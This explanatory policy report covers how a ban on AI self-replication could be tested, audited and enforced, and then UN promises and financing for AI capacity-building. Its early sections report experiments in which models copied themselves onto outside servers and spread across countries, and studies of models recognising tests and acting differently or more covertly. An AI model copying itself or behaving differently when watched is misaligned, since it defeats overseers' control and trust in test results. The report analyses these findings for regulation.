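| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

If each trial took an hour, three million trials would take 1,000 machines about four months. A developer that releases a new model every few months could not wait that long and would need to start again with each model. GPT-5.1 never installed a working copy in the 85 runs where it cooperated, while GPT-5.4, released four months later, did so in a third of them.

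A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single breach proves that the model can cross the red line. Regulators should therefore use tests mainly to catch dangerous models rather than to certify safe ones.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. A hundred rewordings of one scenario may reveal little more than a single trial. Trials are unrepresentative if the model can recognise them and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that one model showed internal signs of recognising a test in 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, 16 per cent of those from a test of destructive coding, and less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

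Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a model could pass a safety test but exceed the limit in ordinary use. The limit is deception in 10 per cent of cases, and the model acts deceptively in 5 per cent of test cases. If it is 20 percentage points more deceptive in ordinary use, its true rate is 25 per cent. Averaging more results cannot reveal the gap, because a model that behaves perfectly in tests and badly everywhere else has the same average, over an equal mix of the two, as one that behaves well half the time in both.

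It is less certain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction to test results.

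Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same task in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use, then reporting the difference. This comparison would be hard to make for the rule on self-copying, because few ordinary jobs give an agent both a reason and the means to copy itself. Evaluators could use realistic server-management tasks, but the comparison would fail if the model had learned to recognise those tasks as tests.

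### Ways of checking

Testing before release is slowly becoming a legal requirement. The EU can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while federal testing in the United States is voluntary. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted for a provision that would require outside evaluators to check leading models for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, want all new systems to pass independent tests against agreed thresholds before release.

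Illinois has gone further than other states on audits. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law, including its own safety framework, so even a perfect audit would not stop a company from releasing a model that can copy itself if its framework allows it. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits.

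Incident reports can reveal what tests missed if the law defines an incident broadly enough. California's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured. A model that copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody would usually fall outside this definition. It would be covered if it deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The engrossed Illinois bill uses the same wording, so both states would learn about many breaches of the copying rule only if the company chose to tell them.

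Employees may be the best source of information about models that a company uses only internally. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main weakness is that these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an unexplained copy in the server logs would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

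Governments could also track compute. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, and relatively few organisations own that much equipment. American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). So far the law mostly relies on companies to self-report. In the EU, for instance, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold for systemic risk. Proposals would add reports from cloud providers, or chips that can prove how they were used.

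Compute tracking would help enforce a limit on training but not a ban on self-replication. One of the Qwen models that replicated itself in the experiments ran on a single chip, and no practical system could track every chip of that kind in the world.

### Ways of enforcing

| Means | In law by early December 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | EU and California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Common penalties under a treaty |
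| Market access | The EU can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Sales only by companies that accept shared red lines |
| Liability | Ordinary negligence law; EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for frontier developers |
| Licences | China registers some public AI services; Illinois requires a filing from 2027 | A licence to train or run frontier models |
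| Shutdown orders | An EU recall is the nearest equivalent | Orders to stop training or internal use |

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with the profit from breaking the rule. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million.

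Losing access to a market would hurt more. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can face a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that if a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, so a promise could become an enforceable limit on one model.

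The Commission seems in no hurry to use these powers. It says its AI Office's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. Such dialogues are reasonable for settling an unclear point of paperwork but too slow for dealing with an escaped model. After AI agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, a European association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response "has been silence", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

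Liability works without a regulator, because victims can sue. It also gives insurers a reason to ask about safety. But victims need a measurable loss to sue, so making an unauthorised copy of an AI system would not lead to a case if it did no damage. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owned.

A licence, by contrast, would require a company to get approval before it acted. Illinois's engrossed bill comes close in form. From January 2027, it would bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. But the statement mostly covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so it serves as a register that helps officials find the right person to call in an emergency. A true licensing authority could refuse a model that had failed the copying test, though critics would reasonably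 worry that it might favour large companies or take too long.

Shutdown orders face a practical problem as well as a legal one. A regulator can order a company to switch off its own servers, but once a model has spread, someone has to find and disable every copy. In one experiment by Air and colleagues, a model spread through a chain of computers from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers had made those computers easy to enter, so a real spread would probably be slower. Even so, a model could spread before anyone has to report it, because the usual deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California.

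### Lessons from two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty but violated it with a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the programme existed until 1992.

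Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Governments may well make the same objections to inspections of AI laboratories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch stockpiles being destroyed. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of another country, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

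The system has been much weaker against hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine. OPCW laboratories also confirmed which nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspections did not prevent these attacks, but they produced evidence from a neutral body, which the Soviet programme's neighbours did not have in 1979. Members used such evidence to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021.

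An AI treaty with inspections would therefore probably work better than one without, but AI models are harder to inspect than chemical weapons. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch it burn, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy elsewhere. Unlike a nerve agent, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight with further training, so a test result may be out of date before the inspector reports it.

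Dangerous biology is closer to AI in these respects. A laboratory can grow a deadly culture from a tiny sample using equipment that also makes vaccines, which is partly why the biological treaty has been so difficult to verify. AI is easier to check than either in one respect, because frontier training depends on a small number of very large data centres, whereas the OPCW has had to deal with thousands of chemical plants. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site able to train a frontier model, even if they could never find every copy of the model afterwards.

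### Designs for an international institution

Proposals for a global AI body differ mainly in how much power they would give it over companies and governments. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. They offer governments a choice of a council, a mechanism linking existing UN agencies, or an observatory to coordinate the work. An observatory would be the easiest to create because it could collect incident reports without inspecting anyone, but a company could decline to report.

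All of these would start with little money or authority. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, received no new funds from the regular UN budget. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund to help poorer countries take part, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. They also propose a safety baseline built from existing texts. That baseline would help a government write its first AI law, but it would not settle the details the copying rule depends on, such as whether a download counts as a copy.

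A body that inspected companies, as the OPCW inspects chemical plants, would need the United States and China to take part. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that neither will currently accept one. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them itself. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

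Inspectors could meet part of China's objection by leaving the weights where they are. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises, and an international inspector could run tests under similar conditions. But the best evidence that a model recognises a test comes from examining its internal workings, which requires much deeper access. An inspection limited enough for China or the United States to accept might therefore miss a model that was hiding its capabilities.

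Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties with agreed red lines now, so that they are ready in a crisis. They point to the 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. A complete American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. Drafting takes few resources, and it would force governments to work through the problems of defining red lines while they still have time. Wilkinson and colleagues also want national AI institutes to have formal authority in an emergency, with agreed procedures for shutting models down.

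A small international testing body looks like the most useful thing to build first. It could write a standard test for copying and immediately run it on open-weight models, which anyone can download without asking a company or a government. This would cover more of the danger than it might seem, since the best open-weight model in the experiments by Air and colleagues did as well as GPT-5.4. Developers that wanted to sell to cautious governments could voluntarily submit their private models. The body's findings would not be binding, but the EU could use them as grounds for restricting a model, and other governments could make passing the test a condition of their contracts.

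## What do countries typically promise when they commit to capacity-building?

Governments usually promise training, internet connections, and cooperation on compute, data and open software. They seldom name a sum of money and only sometimes give a date. Outsiders can judge whether a government has kept a promise only if they know who was to do what, how much, and by when. Most promises about AI capacity leave out at least two of these details.

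The UN General Assembly adopted four of the main texts. Three date from 2024: a resolution led by the United States, another led by China, and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology adopted that September. The fourth is the 2025 resolution that created the scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In 2026 governments added the New Delhi declaration, the results of the Geneva Dialogue and a UN-supported network of AI centres. None of these creates a legal duty to provide help.

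### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States led UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. China led resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. The Assembly adopted both by consensus in 2024, the first on 21 March and the second on 1 July.

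The two sponsors introduced their texts differently. The American representative spoke of the "many existential challenges" that AI poses, according to a United Nations press release. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet gained real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

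Both resolutions promise to bridge the AI divides "between and within countries". The American text treats help for poorer countries as one part of making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". One paragraph lists seven kinds of assistance, and another lists 17 wider measures, most of them safeguards, such as testing systems before use and letting outsiders report flaws. China's text has no such list and mentions testing only in its preamble, as a stage in the life of an AI system. Its main paragraphs concern delivering help through training courses, workshops, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres and support for national AI strategies.

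Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays. Under the American resolution, it could ask for help with data, compute, regulation and "procurement capacity", meaning the skill to buy the right product on good terms. The resolution would also encourage it to test the software first. Under the Chinese resolution, it could ask for courses for its engineers and a place in a joint laboratory. The ministry would need both kinds of help, and Zambia has worked with both sponsors. It co-sponsored the American draft, and that September it joined China in organising the meeting where the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a follow-up plan, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024).

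The American text is firmer about assistance in some respects, although the Chinese text was the one about capacity-building. In the American text, the Assembly "calls upon" states to assist developing countries. In the Chinese text, it calls upon them to strengthen cooperation in general but only "encourages" them to increase training and technical assistance, which is weaker language in UN usage. Only the American text mentions compute. The United States probably needed generous wording to win developing countries' support for a resolution that was largely about safety.

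China's text defines donors more carefully, addressing "in particular developed countries and those developing countries in a position to do so". China describes itself as a developing country, so this wording lets it help without accepting the obligations that poorer states expect of rich ones.

The American and Chinese resolutions both refer to a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", but their sponsors used the phrase for different purposes. In the American resolution, it appears in a paragraph about companies and competition. In the Chinese one, the Assembly calls on the whole "international community" to provide such an environment. China regards American limits on exports of advanced chips as discriminatory, so its diplomats can cite the sentence when they object to those limits, but it does not oblige the United States to sell any chips.

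Only the American text comes close to a red line. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. In a read-out published by the Global Network Initiative, civil-society coalitions cited the resolution in July 2026 as grounds for prohibitions. But the Assembly did not specify which systems it meant, so each government can decide that its own are acceptable. The Chinese text calls for respect for human rights but does not call on anyone to stop using any AI system.

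### Training

Training appears in every main text, probably because it is cheap and donors can provide it without handing over any technology. It can mean a short seminar for regulators, a degree for engineers or an online course. Interpol, for example, offers police forces a free online course on using AI responsibly.

The plan that Wang Yi presented contained one of the clearer promises. China committed to holding ten AI seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Because the promise has a donor, a number and a deadline, anyone with a list of the seminars could check whether China kept it. But it does not specify how long a seminar lasts, how many people attend or what they should be able to do afterwards, so ten two-day events for 20 officials each would satisfy it.

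At the Geneva Dialogue's session on capacity, UNESCO's director-general promised that the organisation and the Varkey Foundation, an education charity, would train more than a million teachers by 2028 (United Nations, *Bridging AI divides*, 2026, automatic transcript). The number of teachers trained is a better measure than the number of seminars held, but it still measures attendance rather than skill.

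The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is vaguer about officials' digital skills. By 2030, governments are to "prioritize and set targets" for these skills. A government could meet this commitment without reaching its targets.

### Connectivity, power and compute

The Compact's most precise promises concern the internet. Governments committed to developing ways to finance connections for the 2.6 billion people still offline, and to connecting every school and hospital, both by 2030. They said they would build on an existing schools programme run by UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

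Even estimates of how many people are offline differ. In July 2026 the ITU's head put the number at 2.2 billion, according to the technology site IT-Online. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that one-third of humanity was offline, which would be about 2.7 billion people. Governments could appear to be making good progress or none, depending on which number they used.

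Networks can also reach people who don't use them. Lesotho's representative told the Geneva session that networks cover the whole country but only half the people have internet access. Some people have to walk long distances to charge a phone. Yet the main texts contain almost nothing about electricity supply. The New Delhi declaration discusses energy, but mainly the need for AI systems to use less of it.

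Promises about compute are common but vague. In the Compact's chapter on AI, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, governments say they "will promote" cooperation to support "affordable compute resources" in developing countries. They do not say who will provide the machines, how many, at what price or by when.

Sharing compute can mean lending time on a supercomputer, discounting cloud services or building a data centre. Lending time is the cheapest and quickest option. Data Science Africa, a network of researchers, was working on AI weather forecasts for farmers but lacked the processing power. The director of the International Computation and AI Network, which links universities with computing centres, told the United Nations session that it had connected the researchers to Swiss supercomputers. But a lender can end the arrangement,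 or give its own researchers priority when the machines are busy.

A domestic data centre gives a country more control but is much harder to provide. The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, said that it needs reliable power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data, all in one place. If one is missing, investors go elsewhere. Promising processors alone may therefore achieve little, which is one argument for the regional pools of processors that delegates discussed in Barbados in November.

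### Data, languages and open models

Most AI models work best in a few widely used languages. Resolution 78/311 encourages states to protect linguistic diversity, "taking into account multilingualism in their training data", and both the American text and the Compact contain similar wording. Doing this requires recording speakers, digitising documents, paying people to label the data and settling who owns it, but none of the three texts assigns that work to anyone.

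Including small languages in AI may also require new methods. A speaker from the UN's forum on indigenous issues, citing the scientific Panel's preliminary report, told the Geneva session that only about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have the foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. He argued that developers cannot build AI for a large language and then scale it down, because small communities have different kinds of data and use the technology differently. If he is right, asking developers to "take into account" small languages will not help much unless somebody pays for the research.

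In New Delhi, leading AI developers separately promised to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", according to a policy brief by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. A hospital in Nairobi could use such evaluations to see whether a chatbot gives reliable advice in Swahili. The evaluations alone would not improve the chatbot, and companies report their progress voluntarily.

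In the Compact, governments promised to "develop, disseminate and maintain" open AI models, along with open data and software, by 2030. But they did not specify a number of models or a level of performance, and companies already release open-weight models for their own reasons, so governments could claim to have kept this promise without doing anything.

All three 2024 texts support technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse or charge the full price. Open models matter partly because a developer that publishes a model's weights has transferred the technology to everyone without negotiating. Secretary-General Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). Resolution 78/311 is more cautious and asks states to weigh the risks of open-source AI as well as the benefits.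 Users still need compute and engineers to run an open model, and its developer may keep the next version private.

### Laws, standards and safety testing

Help with laws usually means advice on drafting them, assessments of what a country lacks, and training for the people who will enforce them. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly called for help with "national regulatory and governance approaches, frameworks and procurement capacity". The resolution set no deadline and did not assign the work to a particular body.

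UNESCO offers something more definite, an assessment of how ready a country is to apply ethical principles to AI. About 80 countries have completed one or are doing so. El Salvador published its assessment in June 2026, and its vice-president told the Geneva session that the report had found gaps between towns and rural areas. These assessments identify problems for governments to solve but do not provide the means to solve them.

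Standards are technical rules that companies and regulators in many countries use, for example on how to document an AI system. In the Compact, governments asked standards bodies to cooperate on AI, and some of those bodies are now trying to include poorer countries. An official of the International Electrotechnical Commission said that developing economies make up more than a third of the countries in the AI committee it runs with ISO, another standards body. Members work by consensus, so a small state can have real influence if it can afford to send an expert to meetings for several years.

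Countries rarely promise help with safety testing. They came closest in the New Delhi declaration, which recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a "collaborative platform consolidating technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". A ministry that downloaded a benchmark would still need engineers to run it and access to the model. Resolution 78/265 encourages testing in general but does not list it among the forms of assistance for developing countries. This omission is serious because governments that buy foreign models have few other ways to check the seller's claims.

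### A seat in negotiations

Governments have fully kept one promise, to share chair positions between developed and developing countries. In its 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly decided that the President of the Assembly would appoint one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country for each Dialogue. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first. The same rule applies to the Panel, whose chairs come from Canada and the Philippines.

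This promise was easy to keep because it cost nothing. The Assembly promised less help with travel to the meetings. It encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel through voluntary contributions, which they must make public, and told the UN secretariat to support both bodies "within existing resources". After Geneva, civil-society groups asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas.

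Participating in a forum is worth more when governments make decisions there. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the Dialogue cannot produce binding outputs, and that the chairs' summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that AI monitoring has helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in illegal fishing fines. It also quotes Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, on the limits of joining late. She called such successes "wins within a system the Pacific did not design".

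### What New Delhi and Geneva added

The New Delhi declaration has unusually broad support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

These governments could agree because the declaration commits them to so little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the endorsers "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without necessarily supporting it, so a country could endorse the declaration and ignore the charter. The declaration covers training, open-source applications, research infrastructure and connectivity, but doesn't specify funding amounts or deadlines.

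The South Centre is more positive, arguing in its brief that the summit, the first in the series held in the Global South, identified developing countries' priorities, which governments can now refine at the UN. That is a reasonable case for the summit as a way to set an agenda. But the UN had already adopted two resolutions and the Compact on much the same subjects, and the declaration is less specific than any of them.

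The first chance to refine the priorities was in Geneva. Governments had said before the meeting that capacity-building mattered most to them. In their summary, the chairs called sustained investment, partnerships and access to technology "essential", according to UN ODET. They did not say who should invest or how much, partly because two chairs summarising a discussion cannot commit 163 delegations to spending money.

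During the capacity session, the requests were more specific than the offers. Japan, for example, described its support for engineers, policymakers and teachers in Southeast Asia and Africa but gave no figures and announced nothing new. South Africa asked for investment in connectivity and cloud computing, better access to data, and training for developers and researchers as well as users. Lesotho proposed a common framework for handling public records, which are often scattered across ministries in incompatible formats. The chairs' summary mentions data as a gap between countries, but its four conclusions do not include Lesotho's proposal.

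### The UN-supported network

The network is the most practical result of the year, though it began well before the Geneva meeting. A UN advisory body on AI recommended it, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya started organising it during the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Governments nominate existing or new centres, and the UN helps them coordinate. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* describes in-kind contributions as part of the plan, so a university might offer course places or computing time instead of money.

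The network opened on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue. Zong (2026) reports in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* that it covered 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations at the time. Institutions from twelve countries and the African Union signed a cooperation framework at the launch. By 17 July, Guterres counted more than 20 countries that had nominated centres.

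Germany was the only Western country with an institution among those signatories, and the United States was not represented. China had a large part in designing the network. Its member, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the planning for an interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules, and worked with partners in Senegal, India and elsewhere. This gives China some influence over how the network runs, but it also reflects which members were willing to do the work.

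Participating countries have so far promised to nominate a centre and to cooperate. UN officials emphasise different things about what should follow. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, does not want people to judge the network by comparing its funding with global investment in AI. *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first* (Gill, 2026) presents the network as a way for countries to learn from each other without depending entirely on outside assistance. His adviser Mehdi Snene is more demanding, and calls in *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (Snene, 2026) for mechanisms that match available resources to real needs. Snene also says the network must not exist "merely for the sake of networking".

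Snene's test is more useful. If each centre published what it could offer and what it lacked, outsiders could count how many requests the others had met. The documents Fudan helped prepare include an "offer sheet" that might serve this purpose. Peer learning suits training and legal advice especially well, because a regulator in Kenya may learn more from one in Brazil than from a supplier in California. It suits compute less well, because members can share only the machines they have. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips and computing infrastructure remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China.

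### What developing countries ask for

International commitments already cover much of what developing countries want, at least in general terms. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes seven requests, including capacity-building partnerships, open-source AI, a substantive role in setting standards, and freedom for each country to regulate in its own way. Governments have endorsed some version of these four, but the requests on three other subjects go well beyond what governments have promised.

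The first promise is money. The statement asks for a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres supports. According to TechCentral, South Africa and other countries pressed for a solidarity fund during the Compact's negotiation. Governments instead asked the secretary-general to develop "innovative voluntary financing options".

The South Centre also wants technology transfer to be "mandated" rather than left to mutual agreement. It worries that countries will otherwise depend on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. But a mandate would be very hard to achieve because private companies own most of the technology, and few governments would force them to share trade secrets with possible competitors. Companies might also stay out of the countries the mandate was supposed to benefit. More open models and public research would be more realistic, though they would only partly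 address the problem.

Data is the third subject of disagreement. The South Centre wants countries to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, control how others use it and share in the proceeds. The Assembly's resolution 78/265 instead urged cooperation on "trusted cross-border data flows", which suits companies that collect data in many countries. The civil-society coalitions want communities, as well as states, to control the use of their data, and ask for data gathered with consent about people missing from existing records. They point out that offline people are largely absent from the data developers use, and that this disproportionately affects women. A government that owned all national data could still misuse it, so the coalitions' approach seems safer for citizens, although it would be slower to organise.

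Developing countries have different priorities. South Africa put infrastructure first in Geneva, while Lesotho's representative said data was a bigger barrier than compute. Ahm Bazlur Rahman, speaking for a Bangladeshi organisation, wanted locally run programmes and lasting finance. He warned that access without capacity creates dependency, and that capacity without local ownership does not outlast the project that paid for it. A single global package would therefore suit some countries badly. That is a good reason for the texts to defer to national priorities, but it does not explain why donors leave out their own contributions.

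### Which promises can be checked

| Type | A real commitment | Money | Date | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten AI seminars for developing countries (China's 2024 plan) | None | End of 2025 | China |
| Compute | Cooperation on "affordable compute resources" (Compact) | None | None | None |
| Data and languages | Regard for multilingual training data (78/311) | None | None | None beyond states in general |
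| Open models | Develop and maintain open AI models (Compact) | None | 2030 | None beyond governments in general |
| Laws and standards | Help with regulation and procurement (78/265) | None | None | None beyond states in general |
| Safety testing | A shared platform of tools and benchmarks (New Delhi) | None | None | None |
| Connectivity and power | Connect all schools and hospitals (Compact); nothing comparable on power | None | 2030 | Governments, building on an ITU and UNICEF programme |
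| A seat in negotiations | One chair from a developing country (2025 resolution) | None needed | Every Dialogue | President of the General Assembly |

Three of these eight commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check whether they were kept: the seminars, the connections for schools and hospitals, and the chair. The one on open models has a date but no measurable target. None of the eight specifies an amount of money. The table includes some of the clearest promises in the texts, so it makes them look more specific than they are overall. Most of the other clauses on AI capacity resemble the one on compute.

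Countries promise training and connectivity in nearly every text, and open technology in most. They rarely promise help with safety testing, and they promise electricity even less often. Donors seem to prefer commitments they can meet through existing programmes. They are most cautious about compute and technology transfer, which would be expensive or might strengthen a competitor.

Governments are more precise when they give work to the UN secretariat. In the Compact, they asked the secretary-general to submit financing options during the Assembly's 2024–25 session, and his report is dated July 2025. In resolution 78/311, they asked him to report on developing countries' difficulties during the following session. To check their own progress, they also scheduled a high-level review of the Compact for the session that begins in September 2027.

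Before that review, a government could make the promise on compute one that others could check. For example, it could promise universities in ten of the poorest countries a million hours of processor time a year until 2030, and ask the ITU to publish how much they used. Donors might choose low numbers, or fewer of them might sign. But a university in Malawi could plan its research around a small, definite allocation, which it cannot do with a general promise of affordable compute.

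## Who pays for AI capacity-building, and what has been delivered?

There is no global fund for AI capacity-building. Poorer countries rely on foreign governments, development banks, companies and charities, and most of the large sums they hear about have only been announced. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out an alternative in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report that governments had requested in the Global Digital Compact.

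### The UN's financing plan

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A tier 0 country has unreliable internet and electricity, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Private investors rarely put money into tier 0 countries because the returns are too low for the risk, so these countries depend on grants and their own revenue. As countries move up the tiers, they can borrow from development banks and eventually attract private capital.

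Existing funding also doesn't reach many of the countries that need it most. In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, but Guterres warned that several announcements from that period had no clear source of funding. Even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

He proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 by giving each a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and foreign partners. Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Donors, UN bodies and recipients would share control, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would close once it met its goals.

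Guterres also listed less usual ways to raise money or make it go further:

- Technology companies could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, and cryptocurrency exchanges could do something similar.
- Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants.
- Investors could buy AI development bonds, which donors would repay over many years.
- Creditors could cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.
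- Grants could reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies, though probably only after a country had left tier 0.

Some of these look weak. At 0.01 per cent, raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions. Guterres cited as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. In France, for example, that charge is a tax, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time. The bonds copy a vaccine scheme in which donor countries signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Guterres thought the bonds would suit data centres, but while a building might last that long, its processors probably won't, so donors could still be repaying investors for machines that nobody uses.

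### What governments did with the plan

The UN General Assembly's main response was its December 2025 *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* on digital development. The Assembly invited the International Telecommunication Union to form an internal task force on gaps in digital finance. The task force must work "within existing resources" and report in 2027. The Assembly also called for a fellowship for government officials and a map of the UN's existing AI training, but the document's paragraphs on AI did not create a fund.

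Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the G77, the developing countries' negotiating group, sought stronger commitments on capacity-building and technology transfer. The EU and others preferred to stay in line with the Compact, and they largely prevailed.

Guterres asked again in New Delhi in February 2026, this time for the full $3 billion. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), he called the sum less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Alphabet. He added that the businesses building AI would benefit too, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

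Five months later, the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) still called the fund "proposed". The UN's news service, republished by allAfrica, described it the same way on 23 November. Xinhua reported that the summit in Barbados that day ended with an appeal to governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more. The appeal did not commit any of them to a sum.

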